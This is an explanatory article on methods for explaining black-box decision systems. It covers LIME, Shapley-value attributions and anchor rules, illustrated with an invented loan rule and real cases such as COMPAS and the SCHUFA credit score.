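# Explaining black-box decision systems, and what explanation does for human autonomy

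## What it means to explain a black-box decision

A black-box decision system turns information about a case into a decision, but its workings are inaccessible to the observer. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Explaining one of these decisions means telling someone, in terms they can follow, why the system produced that result for that case. The research field that develops methods for doing so is called explainable artificial intelligence. The name is fairly recent, but the need is older. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) cites MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s that already had a substantial explanation component.

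Most of these systems are built around a classifier, a program that assigns a case to a class, such as grant or refuse. It receives each case as a list of features, which are recorded properties such as income, age or number of earlier arrests. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write the classifier as a function b that takes a record x and returns a label y, or b(x) = y. In machine learning, a learning algorithm rather than a programmer constructs b, using past records with known outcomes. The decision is what then happens to the person, and the label does not always determine it. A bank may send a refusal letter whenever the label is "refuse", but a judge looks at a risk score and hears the lawyers before deciding about bail.

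An invented lender illustrates the vocabulary. It records three features of each applicant: income and debt, both in thousands, and whether the applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the applicant does not. It grants a loan if income minus debt is at least 25, or if there is a guarantor and income is at least 20. Nobody outside the firm knows this rule. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and no guarantor asks for a loan. The lender refuses because income minus debt is only 20 and there is no guarantor.

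### Secret, or too complex to follow

The lender's system is a black box only because the lender keeps the rule secret. Anyone who saw the rule could apply it by hand. A neural network with millions of learned numbers can be a black box even to its own engineers, who can inspect every number and still be unable to say why it turned down a particular applicant. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, use the term for both situations. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, is both complicated and secret. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, point out that it is complicated because it draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire. It is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot check its calculations, and disclosing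 them would not make the score any simpler.

Pedreschi and colleagues include COMPAS in a list of harmful cases. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their behavior over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. The gap is much smaller by another measure from the same data. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. An explanation of the score would not settle which measure of fairness is right, but it could expose plain mistakes. Rudin and colleagues cite defendants who received wrong scores because of errors in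 their criminal records and had no way to correct them after the decision.

An older case on the list involved no machine learning. At St George's, a London medical school, a computer program did the first screening of applicants during the 1970s and 1980s. The program had no direct information on ethnicity but used surnames and places of birth, and it made women and ethnic minorities less likely to get an interview. According to an editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, a staff member developed the program to reduce the work of selection, and there were hopes that it would also make selection more consistent. Two senior lecturers alerted the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister's statement that the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its admissions procedures.

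Sometimes the only sign of a problem is that several black boxes disagree. When the Consumer Federation of America (2002) and a trade association examined 502,623 credit files, 29 percent of the consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points across the three large US credit bureaus. Outsiders could not tell whether the bureaus held different data, weighed the same data differently, or had made errors.

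### One decision or the whole system

A local explanation accounts for a single decision. For the refused applicant, it could be that income minus debt was 20, the lender requires 25, and there was no guarantor. A global explanation accounts for the system's behaviour on every possible case, which here means stating the full rule. The difference matters even in this small system. For applicants with a guarantor, debt does not affect the decision, because any income of 20 or more is enough. A person who generalised from the refused applicant's explanation would advise these applicants to pay off debts, even though doing so would not help them qualify.

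When a system is too complex to state in full, explainers often train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box. A global surrogate imitates it on all cases. A local surrogate imitates it only in the neighbourhood of one case, which is a set of similar cases, real or made up, that the explainer labels by running the black box on each. Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate or explanation matches what the black box does. If a surrogate for the lender is "grant if income minus debt is at least 25", and it agrees with the lender on 92 of 100 applications, its fidelity is 92 percent. All eight misses are people with guarantors, so the surrogate is wrong in every case where the guarantor clause, which it lacks, decides the outcome. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares labels with the truth, in this case with who would have repaid, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity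 to a lender whose decisions are inaccurate.

Explanation also differs depending on who built the system. Pedreschi and colleagues use the term "explanation by design" when a data scientist develops a model together with its explanation. The developer has the training data, controls the model and can use the explanation as another test before release. They use "black box explanation" when someone tries to explain a system that others designed, usually without access to the training data or the internals. The phrase "by design" has since taken on a narrower meaning. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) reserve it for models that are readable in themselves. They contrast these with post-hoc explanations, which someone produces after the system exists and without changing it. A developer who trains a neural network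 and attaches a post-hoc explanation before release is therefore working by design in the older sense but not the newer one.

### What the explainer can see

Most methods in this field are data-driven. The explainer collects inputs and their outputs, without reading the program, and learns an explanation from these pairs, much as the learning algorithm built the classifier from past records. The result is a hypothesis about the classifier's behaviour, and its quality depends on which pairs the explainer can get.

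Explaining a decision is easiest when the investigator can send the lender any number of invented applications. She can start from the refused applicant and change one thing at a time. The lender still refuses the loan at an income of 34 but grants it at 35. It also grants the loan if the debt is cut to 5, but not if it is cut only to 6. Adding a guarantor also changes the answer. A few dozen more queries would probably reveal that the lender looks at the difference between income and debt.

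Investigators often have only a fixed set of past records. ProPublica studied COMPAS without querying it. It obtained two years of scores, for 18,610 people, through a public records request, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In Germany, the campaign OpenSCHUFA asked people to donate their credit reports from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, more than 3,000 people did so, and in 2018 journalists analysed about 2,000 of the reports. They found people with rather poor ratings about whom SCHUFA held no negative information, and scores that differed by up to 10 percent between two versions of the formula. The journalists stressed that their sample was not representative. They also could not change one entry in a report and see what happened to the score. With records alone, an investigator of the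 invented lender might never discover the guarantor clause if few past applicants had a guarantor.

The problem is worse when the records lack some of the features the system uses. If the guarantor column is missing from the lender's files, applicants with the same income and debt receive opposite answers for no visible reason. If younger applicants have guarantors more often, a surrogate that includes age will show youth as an advantage, although the lender never considers age. Rudin and colleagues argue that this kind of error undermined several attempts to explain COMPAS, including ProPublica's. The public data omit all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse, so in a model without them, their influence shifts to whatever correlates with them. Rudin and colleagues used the documentation to try to isolate the part of the score that depends on age. The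 documentation describes a linear relationship, but they estimated that each additional year lowers the raw general score by 0.056 up to about age 33 and by only 0.021 after 50. After subtracting that part, they found that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. Their reconstruction also rests on assumptions, and they concede that only the score's designers could confirm it.

A company can also replace a secret score with one whose formula is public. In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score that runs from 100 to 999 and adds up published points for twelve criteria. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, around 25 percent of the companies that had used the older industry scores have adopted the new one, and about 50 percent are expected to have done so by the end of 2026. People still complain that they cannot understand their own scores. For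 *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, analysed cases from advice centres between March and May. Consumers said that their ratings fell with the changeover although nothing in their finances had changed, and that when they asked for reasons, they received only general remarks about the procedure. The federation selected striking cases, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they do suggest that publishing a formula may not answer people's questions. Many of these people wanted to know why the new score was worse than the old one, and the new formula cannot show how the old score was calculated.

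### Who asks, and what for

The person affected by a decision usually wants to know why it went this way and what would change it. A counterfactual explanation may be the most useful kind for a refused applicant. It states a small change to the case that would have reversed the decision, such as a debt of 5 instead of 10. If the applicant can pay off that much, he or she has recourse, an action that leads to a better decision. Other applicants want to contest the refusal, perhaps through a lawyer, and *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) treats legal representatives as a group whose needs differ from those of their clients. Martens and colleagues warn that "Why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". The lender's rule is a complete answer to the first question, but it doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid.

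A decision-maker who uses the system, such as a loan officer, doctor or judge, has to decide when to follow it. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance. Learning only that income minus debt fell short is of limited help to a loan officer, unless the officer has information the system lacks, for instance that the applicant repaid the recorded debt last week.

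Developers use explanations to find faults. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies but recognised wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlighted the snow revealed the problem, which test images with the same snow would never have done. An auditor, whether a regulator or a civil rights group, cares less about any single case than about patterns, such as whether the lender's reliance on guarantors shuts out people without wealthy relatives. Finding such patterns requires a global explanation or many local ones.

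These needs conflict. Martens and colleagues note that detail that helps a developer can overwhelm a customer, and that a counterfactual that helps a customer may reveal a threshold the bank considers proprietary. *GFGE* (2026) adds that neither a readable model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need.

### The Pisa programme

In 2018, Pedreschi and colleagues set out to replace various special-purpose techniques with one general approach. They wanted an explanation method to be model-agnostic, so that it works on any black box, and logic-based, so that it expresses its results as rules that people with different expertise can understand and reason with. It should also explain both individual decisions and the system as a whole, with high fidelity to the black box. In their view, no existing method met all these requirements. Global sets of rules tended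 to be either too crude to match the black box or too long to read, while purely local methods gave no picture of the whole. They proposed explaining individual decisions with rules first, using methods such as their own LORE, and then merging similar rules into a global account.

The plan depends on three assumptions. One is that explanations should come in a form close to the language of reasoning, which the group takes to be logic. The 2018 paper does not test this claim about human readers on any people.

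Another is that the decision boundary, the line where the answer flips from refuse to grant, may be very complex overall but is probably simple near any given case. The group bases this on an argument about overfitting, which is when a classifier has memorised accidents of its training records and does badly on new ones. If the boundary were complex around every training case, the classifier would probably be overfitting, and the framework is meant for good classifiers. This argument doesn't show that the boundary is simple around this particular applicant, only that it isn't complex everywhere. How simple it looks also depends on what counts as near. Among applicants without a guarantor, the lender's boundary is a single straight line, where income minus debt equals 25. If the neighbourhood also includes people with guarantors, there is a second line for them at an income of 20, whatever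 the debt.

The remaining assumption is that similar cases tend to have similar explanations, which can therefore be merged. An applicant with an income of 31 and a debt of 10 is refused for the same reason as the original applicant. But if the original applicant had a guarantor, that one change would lead to a loan and an explanation in which debt plays no role. The group claims only "a high chance" of similar explanations, which allows for such exceptions, and how many there are has to be measured in each system.

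The more serious limit is that the method needs access to the black box. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2019) write in *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*, a shorter restatement, that the method carries over to other people's black boxes if the explainer can query them without limitations. Neither the COMPAS investigators nor the OpenSCHUFA journalists had that access. In 2018 the group tested the method on data about COMPAS defendants, but the black box they explained was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, not Northpointe's software. For closed systems, the group suggested platforms where people could pool their decision records, much as OpenSCHUFA did that same year.

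The 2018 paper ends by claiming that explainability serves to check quality, align algorithms with human values, and preserve "human autonomy and awareness in decision making". The group's 2019 paper makes the same claim in its opening paragraph. Autonomy here means a person's capacity to decide and act for their own reasons. Neither paper argues for the claim at any length or specifies whether it means the autonomy of the loan officer, who might otherwise accept the system's output without question, or that of the applicant, who has to live with the refusal.

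## Weighing the features of one decision: LIME and Shapley values

The Pisa group wanted explanations in the form of rules, but two of the most widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, produce feature attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each feature contributed to the output. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs near one case and takes the numbers from that model. SHAP calculates them using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Both methods work on any classifier that the explainer can query freely.

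### How LIME works

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Like the Pisa group after them, they assume that a complicated model can be simple near a single case, and they take it to be almost linear there. LIME makes several thousand altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each one, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using a limited number of features, and presents that model's coefficients as the explanation.

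LIME alters a case differently depending on the kind of data. It removes words from a text and greys out patches of an image, so each coefficient for these data is the weight given to the presence of a word or patch. For a table of loan applications, it draws new values for features such as income and debt.

Formally, LIME chooses from a class of simple models the model g that minimises

L(b, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

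Here b is the black box, whose output has to be a number. It can be the probability of a grant, or simply 1 for "grant" and 0 for "refuse". Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the 2016 version it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. L is the weighted squared error, summed over all the altered copies z:

L(b, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (b(z) − g(z))²

The weights come from an exponential kernel:

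πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original case x, and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of those features by least squares.

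A short list of coefficients can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94 percent of held-out posts right. For one post, LIME gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

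### Five queries to the lender

The lender requires income to exceed debt by at least 25, and the refused applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and no guarantor. Five queries are enough to run a small version of LIME on this applicant. The first query is the applicant's own file, and each of the other four changes one number in it by a fixed step.

| File sent to the lender | Step of 6 | Step of 4 |
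|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | difference 20, refuse | difference 20, refuse |
| Income up | difference 26, grant | difference 24, refuse |
| Income down | difference 14, refuse | difference 16, refuse |
| Debt up | difference 14, refuse | difference 16, refuse |
| Debt down | difference 26, grant | difference 24, refuse |

Suppose all five files have equal weight. With a step of 6, the two files with altered incomes are 12 apart, and the answer rises from 0 to 1 between them, so the slope for income is +1/12 per thousand. The slope for debt is −1/12 by the same reasoning. The fitted surrogate is

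g = 0.4 + (income − 30)/12 − (debt − 10)/12

The coefficients have the right signs, and their equal sizes reflect the lender's use of only the difference. But the surrogate gives the applicant 0.4, while the lender's actual answer is 0. If 0.5 or more counts as a grant, the surrogate's threshold is a difference of 21.2 instead of 25, so an applicant who relied on it might pay off 2 of the debt and be refused again. The presence of a guarantor never varies in these files, so it has no coefficient, even though adding a guarantor would secure the loan.

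With a step of 4, the lender refuses every file and both slopes are zero. This correctly describes what happens when income or debt alone changes by up to 4 thousand, but as an explanation it would suggest that neither matters. For steps between 5 and 10, the slope is 1 divided by twice the step, so it falls from 1/10 to 1/20. The size of the neighbourhood therefore determines whether a feature appears to matter, and how much. A lender that returned probabilities would be easier to explain, because the score could rise slightly from one refused file to another.

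### Dividing the outcome with Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. In its simplest form, the explainer compares the applicant with a reference applicant and divides the difference between their outcomes among the features. Let S be a set of features, known as a coalition. Let v(S) be the black box's output for a file in which the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference's values. With M features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

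φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The last bracket is the change in the output when feature i is added to the coalition. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture. The explainer starts with the reference's file and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output from switching that feature, taken over all possible orders.

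The reference here is a person with an income of 40, a debt of 5 and no guarantor, to whom the lender grants a loan. Switching only the income to the applicant's 30 leaves a difference of 25 between income and debt, which is still enough. Switching only the debt to the applicant's 10 leaves 30, which is also enough. Switching both leaves 20, and the lender refuses. The decision therefore drops from 1 to 0 when the second of these two features is switched, and the whole drop is attributed to that feature. Each is switched second in half of the possible orders, so income and debt each get −0.5. The guarantor gets 0 because neither person has one.

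The applicant can correctly conclude that income and debt contributed equally to the gap between their own outcome and this reference person's. Either an income of 40 or a debt of 5 would be enough alone, although the applicant could easily take the equal attributions to mean that each is half of the problem and both have to change. A second lender might grant loans only to people with an income of at least 35 and a debt of at most 8. The same two people would get the same attributions, −0.5 and −0.5, but here the applicant would have to change both. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the attributions whether one change is enough. The attributions also do not show thresholds, such as the income of 35 that is enough at the first lender.

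Lundberg and Lee justify the formula with a uniqueness theorem. They show that, among explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy means that the numbers, added to a base value, give exactly the black box's output for the case. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if the black box changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's number doesn't fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee these properties, and the small surrogate above lacks local accuracy, since it gives 0.4 where the lender gives 0. But the theorem takes v as given, so it leaves open which reference to use. It also does not show that these properties are the ones a refused applicant needs.

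### Estimating the values with KernelSHAP

The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. Twelve features have 4,096 coalitions, and thirty have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of them. Like LIME, it queries the black box on altered files and fits a weighted linear model, but each file is now a mixture of the applicant's values and the reference's, and the weight depends only on how many features come from the applicant:

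π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of size |S|. With twelve features, a coalition of one feature has 252 times the weight of a coalition of six. A coalition of eleven has the same high weight as a coalition of one, whereas LIME's kernel gives high weight only to files close to the applicant's.

The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the linear model must match the reference and the applicant exactly. In the lender's case, leaving out the guarantor, this fixes the base value at 1 and the sum of the two attributions at −1. The two remaining files, in which only income or only debt has switched, are both grants, so each is fitted best by an attribution of zero for the switched feature. The two files have equal weight, so the best fit is again −0.5 for each feature.

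In tests on decision trees, *An unexpected unity* found that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over a sample of orders. Regression estimates also approach the exact values as the sample approaches the full set of coalitions, as *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes. *PolySHAP* (2026) improves on KernelSHAP by adding terms for features that act together, as income and debt do here, but the computation grows with the square of the number of terms. *PolySHAP* also shows that drawing each coalition together with its complement is equivalent to including all pairs of features, which explains why this common trick works. These advances only bring the estimate closer to the Shapley value for a given v, so they do not help if the reference is badly chosen.

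### Compared with whom?

The lender's explanation changes with the reference. Compared with someone who has an income of 40 and the same debt of 10, the applicant differs only in income, so income gets the full −1. Compared with someone who has the same income and debt but also a guarantor, the missing guarantor gets the −1. The lender would also refuse someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 20. Compared with that person, the applicant's income gets −0.5 and the debt gets +0.5, so the same debt now counts in the applicant's favour.

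In practice, explainers often average over many references and must choose which population to draw them from. An applicant's attributions may depend on whether the bank compares the applicant with all applicants or only with successful ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list zero, the population average and samples of training records among the common choices of reference. They conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and ask researchers to report these assumptions alongside the attributions.

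Correlated features raise a further problem. Suppose a bank records both yearly and monthly income, but its classifier uses only the yearly figure. The marginal approach, which KernelSHAP normally takes, fills in absent features from the references without regard to the features that are present. It gives all the credit to yearly income, but it queries the classifier on files in which the two incomes contradict each other. The conditional approach fills in only values that fit the features that are present. Yearly income can be worked out from monthly income, so the two share the credit equally, although the classifier ignores the monthly figure. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree only when all features are independent.

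Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that KernelSHAP's assumption that features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. They extended the method to dependent features and got closer to the conditional values. Whether the original, marginal values were wrong depends on the question. They are better for finding out which columns the bank's classifier uses, while conditional values are better for finding out what predicts its decisions among real applicants. Aas and colleagues also propose summing the values of dependent features and explaining them as a group, which would remove the puzzle of the two incomes.

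### Files that no applicant would send

LIME's altered copies can be just as odd. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested them on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The black box was a random forest. A detector for records unlike the real ones flagged 35.9 percent of LIME's altered copies but only 10.1 percent of real records it had not seen before.

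Some ways of sampling produce files that could not exist. In another test, Burger added random noise from a bell curve to five numerical features, and about 73 percent of the results broke a physical constraint, mostly because capital gain or capital loss was negative. For the many people who have zero for both, the noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Keeping the correlations between features did not help. With a different set of features, LIME's own sampler produced only 0.2 percent impossible files, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data.

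Correlations did affect how many samples were merely unusual. In breast cancer records, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, 66 percent of the samples were unusual, compared with 12 percent when the noise preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, about 7 percent were unusual with either kind of noise.

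A classifier returns an answer even for an absurd file, and the surrogate fits that answer along with the rest. But unusual files aren't always mistakes. An applicant may want to know what would happen with a much higher income, and the resulting file might resemble nobody's. Burger advises deciding first whether the explanation is about plausible records or hypothetical ones. Sampling from the 150 most similar real records removed all the impossible files, but it requires access to such records, which an outside investigator may not have.

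### How wide is local?

The standard version of LIME for tables, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, divides each numerical feature into four ranges, or bins, with equal numbers of training records. To make each copy in the neighbourhood, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from it. The linear model receives only a 1 or a 0 for each feature, depending on whether the copy's value is in the same bin as the original's. The applicant therefore learns the effect of having an income between, say, 25 and 33 thousand, but not the effect of earning an extra thousand.

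Garreau and von Luxburg found that if the black box is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and a feature that the black box ignores gets a coefficient of zero apart from sampling noise. But the explanation depends only on which bins the case falls into. Two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, and a third whose income is just across a boundary can get a completely different one. They also found that certain kernel widths make a coefficient vanish, and that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for tree-based models. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, had already advised against relying too heavily on the size of the coefficients, because the kernel width affects it in complicated ways.

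Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give LIME's default kernel width as three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which they do not consider truly local. With 13 features the width is 2.7, on a scale where each feature usually has a standard deviation of 1. Narrowing the kernel doesn't reliably reduce LIME's error. In their tests on liver patients' records with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, the error was 0.025 at the default width, 0.449 at a width of 0.3 and 0.047 at 0.1.

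A wide neighbourhood can also hide errors close to the case being explained. Burger fitted linear surrogates to a neural network around 50 cases close to its decision boundary, using only two features and no distance weights. Only 4.3 percent of the samples fell in the innermost region around each case. The mean squared gap between surrogate and network was 0.109 there, about twice the average of 0.054 for the whole neighbourhood. An applicant who saw only the average would be too confident in the explanation.

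### Running it twice

Both methods sample at random, so a second run on the same case gives somewhat different numbers. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeated both methods on 120 people from the Adult dataset. The median rank correlation between two runs, where 1 means the features were ranked identically, was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The top three features were typically the same in both runs. As a share of all the attributions, LIME's number for age changed about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's. The two methods did not have equal computational budgets, so these results compare them at common settings, not at their best.

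The way a bank records a feature can change an explanation more than random variation between runs does. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three broad bands before passing it to the same classifier. The predicted class changed for only 5.8 percent of people. For 94 percent, the class stayed the same, but KernelSHAP's number for age changed by more than almost all the changes seen between runs. The ordering of the features hardly changed. A bank could therefore ignore this effect if it only told customers which three features mattered most, but not if it told them how much each one mattered.

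Burger also varied only LIME's sampling. Between two samples drawn from the same pool of similar real records, the most important feature differed for 8 percent of people. When Burger shuffled the columns of one sample, which broke the links between features, the top feature changed for 20 percent. With LIME's own sampler, it changed for 90 percent, but that sampler covers a much wider population, so this figure mixes several effects. More worryingly, all the surrogates built from similar real records, shuffled or not, were almost equally close to the black box on new cases. Two surrogates with similarly good fidelity can therefore give an applicant different main reasons for a refusal.

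The two methods' numbers also mean different things. With the settings Patel used, a SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference in probability between the case and the background, while a LIME coefficient is a slope, the change in output when the feature rises by one standard deviation. A person can have a steep slope for income and a SHAP value near zero because their income is close to the reference.

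### What newer versions change

Many later papers try to fix LIME's faults. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) report in *Which LIME should I trust?* that more than 21,000 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025. They sort the faults that later versions address into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. They also warn that the faults interact, so a change that reduces one can worsen another.

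One repair is to sample only where the kernel has weight. LEMON, a method from 2023, picks a random direction from the case and then a random distance that follows the kernel, so it doesn't query distant files that would barely count. HF-LIME, by Shrestha and colleagues, keeps this sampling but replaces the straight line with a curved surrogate, a sum of hinge functions. Each hinge is flat up to some value and rises or falls in a straight line beyond it, so income can have one slope below 35 and another above. On five datasets and three kinds of classifier, LEMON's error was on average 47 percent below LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65 percent below. Much of the gain therefore came from better sampling, and the curves removed about a third of the remaining error. HF-LIME did worse than LEMON, however, for a neural network on breast cancer data at the default width.

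*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) looks for the decision boundary directly. From each of 150 points near the case, it searches for the smallest change that reverses the black box's answer, and then for the smallest change that restores the original answer. This gives a pair of points, one just on each side of the boundary. For the refused applicant, one pair would lie around an income of 32.5 and a debt of 7.5, where the difference is 25. A surrogate trained on such pairs would put the turning point close to 25, whereas the five-query surrogate put it at 21.2.

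Khadka and colleagues measured fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces. Across six datasets and three types of neural network, the best version of ABLE averaged 0.906 and LIME averaged 0.502. They measured stability by comparing the five most important features before and after a slight change to the case. The overlap score was 0.90 to 0.93 for the versions of ABLE and 0.88 for LIME.

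Two details weaken this comparison. Each method's R² is measured in its own neighbourhood, and ABLE uses a small one, which makes a linear fit easier. Three of ABLE's four versions also need access to the network's internals to compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. The fourth, which only queries the network, scored 0.831, still well above LIME, but took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. On one network trained on the Adult data, LIME scored 0.946 and the best version of ABLE scored 0.874.

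A decision tree can also replace LIME's linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit an ordinary tree to the altered copies, then convert it into a small neural network with softened thresholds and train it further. Fidelity was higher than with a linear surrogate on seven of eight datasets. The largest gain was on California house prices, where R² rose from 0.297 to 0.960, though an ordinary tree alone reached 0.890. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate did better, at 0.865 against 0.713.

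The more flexible surrogate also varied more from run to run. On images of handwritten digits, its stability score, which measures how similar repeated explanations are, was 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear version. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that the extra variation may help people discover a more faithful explanation, but an applicant who receives only one explanation cannot benefit from it. A tree does give this applicant the thresholds that the attributions leave out, because its path from the first question to the final answer is a list of conditions, such as an income below 35 and a debt above 5.

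## Explaining decisions with if-then rules

For the refused applicant, whose income is 30 and debt is 10, a decision tree could give this rule: if income is below 35, debt is above 5 and there is no guarantor, then refuse. People can apply such a rule without arithmetic, but it has exceptions. Someone with an income of 34, a debt of 6 and no guarantor meets all three conditions and still gets the loan, because income minus debt is 28. Of the 25 combinations of whole-number incomes from 30 to 34 and debts from 6 to 10, the lender accepts 10. The rule tests income and debt separately, while the lender uses the difference between them, so anyone who explains this lender with simple rules has to decide how many exceptions to allow.

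### Anchors: conditions that settle the answer

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, set a limit on the exceptions. An anchor is a rule that fits the case and almost settles the outcome, so that changes to features outside the rule rarely change the answer. Precision is the share of files satisfying a rule A that get the same answer as the explained case x:

prec(A) = P(b(z) = b(x) | z satisfies A)

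Coverage is the share of all files that satisfy the rule:

cov(A) = P(z satisfies A)

For tables, each file z is a row from a set of real records, and the explainer overwrites the features in the rule so that the rule's conditions hold. Ribeiro and colleagues look for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. Because the explainer can only estimate precision from a sample, they formally require the true precision to reach this threshold with a probability of at least 0.95.

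The search starts from a rule with no conditions, which covers everyone, and adds one condition at a time. Suppose the lender's applicants have incomes of 20, 30, 40 or 50 and debts of 0, 10, 20 or 30, with every combination equally common. One applicant in five has a guarantor, regardless of income and debt. The search can draw three conditions from the refused applicant's file: an income of at most 30, a debt of at least 10, and no guarantor.

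| Rule for "refuse" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Income at most 30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| No guarantor | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Debt at least 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Income at most 30, no guarantor | 0.875 | 0.40 |
| Income at most 30, debt at least 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| All three conditions | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The income condition has the highest precision on its own, so it goes in first. The guarantor condition comes next, and the debt condition then raises precision to 1. The anchor has no exceptions, because the difference between income and debt can't exceed 20 for anyone who meets it. But it leaves out the thresholds of 35 and 5, and it doesn't cover people with an income of 32 and a debt of 10, whom the lender also refuses. An anchor describes cases where the decision reliably stays the same without showing where it changes, so it is of little help to an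 applicant who wants a different decision.

The result also depends on the population. If only 4 applicants in 100 had a guarantor, the rule with income and debt alone would reach a precision of 0.96. That meets the standard, so the search would stop there and the applicant would receive a rule that never mentions guarantors.

With many features, estimating the precision of every candidate rule would take too many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat each rule like a slot machine with an unknown chance of winning. A pull means running the black box on one file that satisfies the rule, and it wins if the answer matches the applicant's. The search keeps an upper and a lower bound on each rule's precision. It samples the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound until the rival's upper bound is at most 0.1 above the leader's lower bound. It then keeps sampling the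 leader until it is clear whether its precision passes the threshold.

Adding only the best condition in each round can lead to a poor rule, because the search never removes a condition. The full version therefore tracks ten candidate rules at once and returns the anchor with the highest coverage it has found. Coverage sometimes takes too much computation to measure. For text, according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default code looks for the shortest anchor instead, since shorter rules tend to have higher coverage. *MAnchors* (2025) reduces computation by storing rules from earlier cases and adapting them to new ones.

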